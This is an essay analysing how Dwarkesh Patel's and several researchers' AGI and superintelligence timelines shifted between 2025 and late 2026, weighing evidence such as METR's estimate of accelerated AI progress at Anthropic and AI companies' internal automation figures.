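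Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability. If competition let a firm replace a $100,000 employee with $1,000 worth of tokens, only 1 percent of the salary would show up as AI revenue. But cheap tokens can't explain the gap in 2025, because employers were still paying the salaries.

The usual explanation was diffusion, the slow spread of any new technology through the economy. Patel called this "cope". He argued that an AI worker should be much easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's entire Slack history in minutes and start with everything the other copies had learned there. Hiring people is also risky because it is hard to tell who is good, whereas a firm that has vetted one copy of a model can start another. He quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argued that AGI will be able to do whatever lets skilled and enterprising immigrants join the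 economy immediately.

This is a good answer to anyone who thought the models of 2025 were already AGI, but few people did. A useful tool that still needs supervision can spread slowly for ordinary reasons. Amodei's example was Claude Code, which is very easy to install. Individual developers and start-ups still adopt it many months before a large food company does, because the food company has to get legal approval and set it up for everyone. They all have access to the same model, so the model's abilities can't explain the delay.

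Still, the delay explains only a small part of the gap. If revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had, adopting everything six months sooner would roughly triple it, but Patel was trying to explain a factor of thousands.

A reader of the December essay suggested that the missing element was software. Programmers got much more out of Claude through Claude Code than they had through a chat window, and building Claude Code took serious engineering. If nobody had built it, Patel might have concluded that the best models were useless for programming. Models might be equally underused in other fields where nobody has made a comparable investment.

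This fits the fact that most of AI's economic value was coming from programming. Patel's own explanation fits too, because automatic checks are also easiest to find in programming. Later events support a mixture of the two explanations. Agents for other kinds of office work improved greatly in 2026, which suggests that better software helped, but the best still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

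### Moving the goalposts

In December, as in July, Patel defended skeptics for moving the goalposts, this time using his own mistaken expectations as the example. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had since dealt with general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he had thought were the obstacles to AGI, but AGI still hadn't arrived by his 95 percent standard. He concluded that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realized.

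He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would again be explaining that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z".

Someone who reasons this way could keep adding missing abilities and never have to admit that AGI is close. Patel limited this danger by tying AGI to a share of jobs, which stays the same when the list of missing abilities changes. But his expectation of further obstacles rests on only three earlier ones and leaves open how long each new one would last. If researchers cleared each in six months, the obstacles would hardly affect the date.

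### A decade or two

Patel didn't expect companies to overcome these obstacles simply by doing more reinforcement learning. He knew of no public trend for reinforcement learning as regular as the one for pretraining, and accused optimists of using the prestige of pretraining to justify forecasts about reinforcement learning.

Patel quoted the best public estimate he could find, Ord's discouraging estimate that an improvement comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning as before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also used OpenAI's benchmark results to show that giving a reasoning model 100 times as much computing power when it answers improves it about as much as giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

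Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that such estimates rested on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Amodei told Patel that, on a wide variety of tasks, performance rose by a similar amount each time Anthropic multiplied the training. Ord's worry, however, was about the size of each gain, and Amodei gave no figures for that.

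Patel now expected AGI "in the next decade or two", or roughly between 2035 and 2045, and gave no probability. In July he had thought it likely within ten years, so his forecast had probably moved a little later, though both statements are loose. He said continual learning as good as a person's might take another five to ten years, which means late 2030 to 2035. In June he had given 2032 as his even-odds date, which falls inside that range.

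His view of how continual learning would arrive had changed more. In June he had imagined that copies of an AI might quickly become superintelligent by pooling what they learned at work. In December he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had made famous in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. He predicted that some company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress but far below human level, and that rivals would soon work out the method and copy it.

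He also expected diminishing returns from the pooling. A thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. That may underestimate the value of rare cases. As a reader pointed out, replacing a worker completely can be worth far more than doing 90 or 99 percent of the job, and the last few percent may be the things that only the millionth copy runs into.

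Still, the essay's subtitle described Patel as "explosively bullish in the long term". He argued that in knowledge work the best people produce a hugely disproportionate share of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally good. Comparing models with the average worker therefore made them look more valuable than they were. But once a model matched the best people, every copy would too.

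## 2026: why he came to expect superintelligence by 2030

Patel's forecast changed only a little in the first half of 2026. In February he was still asking Dario Amodei why Anthropic needed so much reinforcement learning if its models would soon learn the way people do. In May he said he expected the decisive change in five to ten years. That sounds sooner than the "decade or two" he had written in December, although he may have meant a different event.

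### What he doubted in June

He explained his remaining doubts in June, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, would be AGI. Sanderson had expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now said this answer had been wise. Patel then asked whether there would still be plenty of work an AI couldn't do even if it passed a much harder test, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each.

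Sanderson thought it depended on what the solution required. It might require only a link between two distant subjects. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery found a formula describing pairs of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and the physicist Freeman Dyson recognized it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A language model is trained on both subjects, so it might find such a link without two specialists having to meet, but that skill has little to do with editing a podcast. A solution might also require a whole new theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem seems to have done, and Sanderson would be surprised if an AI that could build one didn't change the rest of the economy too.

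Patel had long asked why models that know so much never put two facts together and discover something. Then a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. This looked to him like the kind of discovery he had asked for. He admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost" and proposed harder tests, such as posing a question worth asking or inventing a concept that opens up a new field.

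His example was group theory. Niels Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois proved it in a different way that led to group theory, which physicists and cryptographers eventually found very useful. At the time, reviewers rejected Galois's papers. Training that rewards a correct proof would reward both proofs equally, and Patel thought it might take a hundred years to verify that Galois's was more valuable. He expected AI to produce work like Galois's eventually, perhaps soon, but not with the current form of reinforcement learning.

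In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A week later Patel interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on systems of many agents (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). The solution had taken 10,000 agents 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. Patel said he was shocked by the scale, and calculated that one person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to get through that many tokens. (This assumes about 270 tokens a minute, roughly the speed of brisk speech.) He was surprised that so many agents could work together without losing more of their effort to coordination, though he said they might have lost a lot.

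Brown replied that nobody had good science on teams of this size. Splitting up the work is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context, but one agent working at the same speed would have needed a century.

Six days before that interview appeared, Patel opened his debate with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill by asking for the most likely technical reason why 2036 would *not* be full of superintelligences. This suggests his timeline had shortened, though an interviewer's question isn't a forecast. In December he had expected AGI between about 2035 and 2045, so a 2036 without superintelligences would hardly have needed explaining.

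### From mathematics to AI research

On November 13 Patel wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. He now thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow soon after, by 2030 but plausibly as early as 2027.

His argument starts with how quickly AI improved at mathematics. By his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They won gold at the Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He understates what AI could do in 2024, because Sanderson had told him that it nearly won gold that year with the help of a brute-force geometry solver. But he is right about the overall progress, and anyone who had judged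 the future by the models of 2024 would have been badly wrong within two years.

Patel then conceded that AI had done all this without the abilities he and Sanderson had discussed in June. He quoted a recent essay by Toby Ord, who saw "very little evidence" that AI systems could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that, put another way, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem *without* being able to do those things.

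He thought this mattered even more for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, and they value settling a conjecture largely for the ideas it produces. AI companies want a training method that costs less or produces a smarter model, and they don't need to know why it works. Patel pointed out that the past decade and a half of deep learning had not required much new theory. So a system that could only solve one well-defined problem after another would be of limited use to mathematicians but enormously valuable to an AI company.

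His main example was the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas argues in a half-finished blog post that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, could carry information across long passages and let more of the training run in parallel. Patel believes AI is unusually good at this kind of work because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighboring fields.

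The example benefits from hindsight, because Douglas knows which of the ideas circulating in 2015 to combine, while a researcher at the time had many others to choose from. But an automated laboratory wouldn't need to choose so well if it could try most of them.

In *Responding to objections*, on November 24, Patel explained how much he expected automated research to speed up AI progress. He imagined a single year with as much progress as there had been between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and GPT-6, or about six years' worth. He thought the resulting systems would be generally capable in the way people are, and would soon be better than people at everything.

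### Is AI progress already twice as fast?

Patel's best evidence that this had already begun was METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment lasted eleven weeks, ended in late October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

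The central number is METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brought about as much progress as two years had before. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

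This result depends quite a lot on the analysis method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable choices, and only 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR could explain the lower figure in two ways. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

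It also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) The unreleased models make that argument hard to believe. But because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's confidence rests partly on information nobody else can check.

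METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. That is less than it may sound. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of the increase is 0.72. Without AI's help the pace would still be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old one. So AI is making Anthropic's progress about

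1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times

as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits what Anthropic had said in August when, as Benzinga (2026) reported, it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Even a 1.6-fold speedup is large, because experiments still need chips and time, so faster coding doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making every employee four times as fast at everything would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. By that conversion, METR's figure implies a workforce more than three times as productive. The post calls a fourfold gain from Mythos very unlikely, but says that believing in one would cut the median time until AI matched people at AI research from five years to perhaps two and a half. A forecaster who accepted both estimates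 would have had good reason to shorten their timeline about as sharply as Patel did.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and hadn't seen the redacted material, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met the threshold for doubled progress.

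One can use METR's range to test Patel's date. Suppose that the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is six years of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and that another step of the same size would be enough for superintelligence. If the pace stays constant from November 2026 on, the step takes this long:

| Pace, compared with 2024–25 | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5.5 | Spring 2032 |
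| 1.4 times | 4.3 | Early 2031 |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 | Early 2030 |
| 2.9 times | 2.1 | Late 2028 |
| 6 times | 1.0 | Late 2027 |

On these assumptions, Patel's 2030 date requires hardly any further acceleration if METR's main estimate is right. Only his "plausibly as early as next year" requires the sixfold speed-up. The dates also differ by more than four years, and they would be even harder to predict if the pace kept increasing. Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

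The weakest assumption is that one more step is enough. The last step of that size took models from GPT-3 to solving Millennium Prize problems, but they still couldn't edit Patel's videos. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it was uncertain how these scores relate to ability in the wider world. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life" in that work, which gives some support to "a couple of years" but little to "a couple of months".

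### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Patel also cited figures that AI companies had published about themselves. At the beginning of the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by coding-agent use each used about $1,000 worth a day. By the end of August, they were using over $7,000 worth. That is nearly three doublings in three months, which agrees with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By November, some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

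These dollar amounts measure how much the agents run, at the prices a customer would pay. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, and a researcher who can start another agent for free will often do so even if it might not help. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organization has the same limitation, since an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea counts as a full workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the figure counts hours of running time, not discoveries.

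OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that Patel cited, warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But OpenAI also announced that it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised for that month, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is within Patel's timeframe of a couple of years.

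Success rates are more informative than running time. Udinmwen, citing a November update by OpenAI, reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. So even among tasks with fairly clear outcomes, an agent might do some parts of a researcher's work well and others poorly.

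Patel's other figure was that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. This is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. (The others concern how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.)

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains how Anthropic arrived at the number. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a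 task from general instructions while people only supervise. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work.

A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is striking, even if the ratings are somewhat generous. But the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster the work gets. If those tasks took up 26 percent of everyone's working time, Claude reduced that time to zero, and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To get the much larger gains Patel expects, Claude would have to speed up most of the remaining work too, including the tasks hardest to hand over.

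In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's programmers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* similarly calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. The companies' figures are good evidence that AI has changed how researchers work, but METR's assessment, despite the redactions, is much better evidence of how much faster the models themselves are improving.

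### The premise he gave up

In his November replies, Patel said he still believed that the models' missing learning abilities reduce their productivity, as he had argued for a year and a half. He said people were totally wrong to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work, and that AI was still worse than people at almost everything.

In December he had combined this with a second premise, that an AI without the basic learning abilities of a child was very unlikely to find the algorithm for AGI. If so, AGI would have to wait for human researchers to solve continual learning. By November he had given up the second premise. He thought that an AI could do most of the research without being able to learn on the job, because it could try out ideas and measure which ones worked.

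Patel's change of mind was narrow. In the June interview, he told Sanderson that new concepts drive much of the big progress in mathematics and in science generally, and that current training didn't seem able to produce them. His November argument doesn't depend on AI having learned to invent new concepts since then, because he had decided that AI research mostly doesn't need them.

The change also removed his reason for expecting progress to slow after 2030. In 2025 he thought that computing power couldn't keep growing fourfold a year, and that better algorithms would then have to come from people who had already found the easy ones. Automated researchers would supply much new labor just as that growth ended. If they can do six years of research in one, it matters less that solving each problem in AI has so far revealed another. Even if Patel is right that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z",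 all three might arrive in the same year.

The Navier–Stokes result supports the new premise in a way Patel doesn't seem to have mentioned. A person working on such a problem for years has to remember what failed in the first year. The 10,000 agents finished in less than four days, so they never needed to learn anything over months. Enough agents working at once can shorten some projects until on-the-job learning hardly matters. They can't shorten every project this much, because training a large model takes weeks however many agents are available. In that kind of research, judgment built up over earlier runs is still valuable, and OpenAI says people still provide it.

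His December argument about revenue rested on the gap between AI revenue and the world's wages, which were about 2,500 times larger in 2025. Todd has since found, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but he warned that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

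Anthropic's revenue had grown nearly tenfold in 2025, but even slower growth could close much of the gap. Fivefold growth in 2026 would raise the two companies' combined revenue from about $20 billion to $100 billion, or 1/500 of the $50 trillion that people earn. Eightfold growth would raise it to $160 billion, or about 1/300, and a second eightfold year would take it past $1 trillion before the end of 2027.

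A gap of several hundredfold would still be good evidence that AI doesn't do most knowledge work, as Patel said in December and also accepts in his November replies. But on his new view, revenue isn't much of a guide to when superintelligence will arrive, because he expects the decisive improvement to come from research inside a few companies, which could happen while most offices still use AI only for minor tasks.

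### Who decides what counts as better?

Ord's point about mathematics is a stronger objection to this argument than Patel's reply suggests. People had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and agreed on what would count as a solution long before any AI worked on it. An automated AI researcher similarly needs someone to specify what it should improve. Cindy Wu, a reader, made this objection on X, arguing that turning a vague idea such as intelligence into a number that models can raise without cheating is "most of the game of making AGI".

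Patel answered that good measures already exist. In pretraining, the standard measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and he regards this as the basis of progress there, not just a sign of it. He suggested others that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or how soon an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

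Prediction error is a convincing example because it is easy to measure and has guided researchers well for years. The others are weaker. Researchers who keep adjusting a model until it learns video games quickly need a constant supply of unfamiliar games, and may end up with a model that is good at learning games in particular. Nearly every attempt at the general relativity test would fail, and by Patel's own arithmetic of November 2025, such a test provides almost no information. It would be very useful for recognizing a breakthrough but would give researchers little help in working toward one.

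His better reply was that improvements in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to get better scores in translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images too. Reasoning models began with high-school mathematics and simple programming problems and are now useful in many other areas. If that continues, nobody needs a perfect definition of intelligence, because an improvement found with a narrow measure will often help elsewhere. But Patel's examples were all successes. Models that can solve famous problems still can't edit a video, which is evidence that improvement doesn't spread everywhere.

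Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel had studied this with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public collections of pretraining text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years to see which had contributed more to progress. Patel guessed that the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. They found that the data explained more of the improvement than the designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text. Since people who know only machine learning can do this work, Patel expects automated researchers to do it too.

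That result helps Patel's case, because filtering text is measurable drudgery that AI could take over. It also makes his transformer example less important, since new designs made the smaller contribution. But the study covers only pretraining. For reinforcement learning, companies still buy much of what they need from outsiders, including the doctors and other specialists whose employment Patel had found so telling in December. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert wrote that more of these suppliers than he had expected had passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. Many researchers told him that much of the material was bad, yet the leading companies clearly found it worth buying. AI could probably improve the bad environments, as Lambert expects, but it would have a harder time replacing a specialist who knows what good work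 looks like.

### Faster engineering or a different kind of model

Lambert accepts much of what Patel says about automation. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He also finds it reasonable to predict that companies will automate a good part of pretraining research in two or three years, including the choice of data and model designs, at least for models like today's. He thinks researchers who expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs are reading too much into this acceleration in engineering. In his view, it will make experiments far easier and AI much cheaper, but "will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

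He and Patel therefore disagree mostly about what the extra experiments will find. Patel thinks the missing ability to learn on the job is one more improvement that a patient search can discover, in which case automated research should reach it quickly. But if it needs a kind of model that nobody has thought of measuring, a faster search among today's designs could miss it for years. O'Neill, who trains models at Baseten, similarly argued in the September debate that everything depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

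In the same debate, Millidge answered that AI might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark while some gap between benchmarks and reality persisted. He thought this unlikely because he already saw reinforcement learning generalize. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes everyone, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so, and he found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen. None of them could identify a definite barrier, though Patel had no experiment ruling one out.

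## How his guests changed their forecasts

Several researchers who had debated timelines with Patel gave new forecasts in 2026, and most of the new dates were earlier. Some had changed their minds, while others were partly forecasting a different milestone. The passing of time also complicates the comparison, because a researcher who says in 2023 that AGI is three years away, and repeats this in 2026, has moved the predicted date from 2026 to 2029.

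| Guest | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025: intelligence explosion, median 2028 | November 2026: AI that replaces human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Moved later in 2025, then earlier |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025: AI that can do all remote work, about 2045 | November 2026: "full automation", median 2040 | About five years earlier, if the milestone is the same |
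| Sholto Douglas | May 2025: AI could automate white-collar work within five years | Autumn 2026: AGI possible within a few years | No clear change |
| Ryan Greenblatt | June 2025: "things going crazy", median about 2032 | Spring 2026: AI worth more to AI research than all the people, median early 2031 | Partly a different milestone |
| Beren Millidge | December 2025: slightly longer timelines, no date | September 2026: superintelligence in about five years | Unclear without an earlier date |
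| Paul Christiano | October 2023: AI able to build a Dyson sphere, 15% by 2030 | November 2026: superintelligence within a year, one chance in three | Much earlier |

### Kokotajlo returned to 2027

Kokotajlo's forecast moved in the same directions as Patel's, but he and his colleagues recorded each step. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the dates in their scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their medians were somewhat later, and 2027 was only the most likely single year. In November 2025, they added a note clarifying this.

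The most likely year can come before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50 percent.

In his June 2025 reply to Patel, Kokotajlo expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by early 2028. Around the end of that year, his median for a similar milestone, the "automated coder", was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his research group, the AI Futures Project, he then moved that median to mid-2028. The automated coder is probably the easier milestone, because a company might prefer its AI to its engineers before the AI could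 beat the best of them. If so, the delay in 2025 was larger than the dates suggest.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had more data and had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. The same arithmetic, counting from April 2025, would put the change between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

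Kokotajlo's clearest change of mind came in November. In August he had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group, including Kokotajlo, now expected the same milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

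Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They estimated from METR's figures that AI's help alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, the most aggressive they had, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

Lifland and colleagues used this surprise to estimate a date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and extending workers' estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those simulations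 was February 2027.

That last method is less reliable than it looks, because such a large speed-up was very unlikely under the model and the group had to rely on a small and unusual set of simulations. The group looked into why the model had failed but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several of them depend on recent data from a single company, so their agreement on late 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

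According to the title of his group's post, the intelligence explosion looked likely "in 2027 after all". On the podcast that month, Kokotajlo sounded a little less certain, telling Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 but might come in 2028 or 2029. Patel introduced him as expecting superintelligence in 2027, a stronger claim. Kokotajlo's group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better than the top experts would arrive before 2028.

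### Erdil's thirty years were really twenty

On Erdil's first episode, in April 2025, Patel asked him when he expected AI that could replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, specifying that he meant "literally everything" a person can do remotely. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Patel then asked why it would take "another 30" years. The episode's title also put AGI 30 years away, though that was never Erdil's estimate.

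Erdil's expected wait fell from about 20 years in April 2025 to about 13 and a half in November 2026, if he meant the middle of each forecast year. More than a year and a half of that difference is the time between the two interviews. The other five years are a revision, provided he was forecasting the same thing both times.

Patel gives Erdil's 2040 median for "full automation" without defining the term. If it means all remote work, Erdil's forecast moved by five years. If it also includes physical work such as plumbing, which presumably takes longer to automate, his forecast moved by more.

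In 2025 Besiroglu explained their long timelines by counting major abilities. Over the previous decade, he said, AI had gained one about every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning. Each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. AI might still need several more, such as staying coherent over long projects and understanding images and sound as a person does. He thought computing power could grow another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before it took up a sizable share of the world's output, which would be enough for only one more ability at the old rate.

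The count depends heavily on how one defines an ability, and on the assumption that each new one takes as much to develop as the last. Patel objected that reasoning had required only a little extra training once good language models existed. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only because of years of earlier work, and that agency might look just as simple in hindsight.

Erdil also argued that people underestimate how much a job involves. Hardly anyone is paid only to book flights, he said, and even a travel agent spends most of the day on other things. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 but didn't think this would matter much. Patel later made a similar argument about the biologist's slides, although Erdil was counting the abilities AI lacked and Patel was asking how a model would learn each small task.

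Erdil's view of the models seems to have changed a lot. In 2025 he said AI still seemed very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game downloaded from Steam, the online game store. Besiroglu said he would revise his views substantially if an AI could finish such a game. In November 2026, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam by the following year. He also expected it to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His 2040 median presumably already accounts for both predictions.

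The other change concerns an intelligence explosion, which Erdil and Besiroglu thought implausible, according to Patel's notes for the 2025 episode. They argued that AI research depends on experiments, so a huge number of automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would soon run short of computing power. Besiroglu admitted that the data on this were poor, because no company had ever enormously increased its research staff without adding chips.

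By November 2026 Erdil was willing to give a 10 to 20 percent chance of an explosion driven by better software alone within three years. (Patel summarized this as around 20 percent before 2029, which was only about two years away.) Erdil still named this as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano. So he still had his doubts about experiments, but he no longer treated them as nearly decisive.

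Erdil and Kokotajlo have disagreed about timelines for years. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra in which each person's timeline was about three times as long as the next, which would have made his about nine times as long as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo now expects automated research in about a year, and Erdil expects full automation to take more than 13 years. These are different milestones, but the ratio between the two forecasts is at least as large as it was in 2023.

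### Greenblatt changed his mind and his milestone

In his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt gave a median of 2032 for "things going crazy", which is hard to compare with other forecasts. His later forecasts are more precise. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that full automation of AI research within three years now seemed about half as likely as before. His overall timelines had also lengthened somewhat.

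Greenblatt changed his forecast two and a half months after Patel's essay, but his reasons were about the pace of progress. METR measures AI by how long people take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought a great expansion of reinforcement learning might let AI manage eight-hour tasks by August, but he saw progress only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

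Early in 2026 he changed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he wrote that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and that their successors had exceeded them again. He had also watched agents complete programming projects that would take a person months or years, as long as a computer could easily check the results. He had expected AI to handle such projects up to about four times as long as METR's tasks, but the limit seemed to be about 20 times as long.

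An agent can do this by writing its own tests and improving the program until it passes them. Even if it makes poor choices, it usually gets a chance to correct them. Greenblatt found the models' judgment much worse on his own safety research, where they sometimes decided a result was good when it wasn't. He thought this kind of judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

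He therefore raised his estimate that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Part of the increase came from a new definition. He gave 30 percent to "AI R&D parity", the point at which an AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. He gave perhaps 26 percent to full automation, when firing them all would slow the work by only about 5 percent. So his estimate for full automation rose by about 11 points, and the easier milestone accounted for the other four.

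His median for parity was early 2031, and his median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was about three and a half years later, in 2034. These forecasts show that he had become more optimistic about AI progress since the previous autumn, but not that he expected drastic change any sooner than he had in June 2025. Although the parity date is about a year earlier than 2032, AI research could reach parity some time before drastic change begins.

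Greenblatt was also a guest on Patel's show in the summer of 2026. In September, Patel repeated one of Greenblatt's arguments to other researchers, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Greenblatt had argued that AI companies could train models in simulations that reward progress in science generally as well as in AI research. If that works, the skills he found lacking in the spring might improve along with those that are easy to check.

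### Millidge and Douglas

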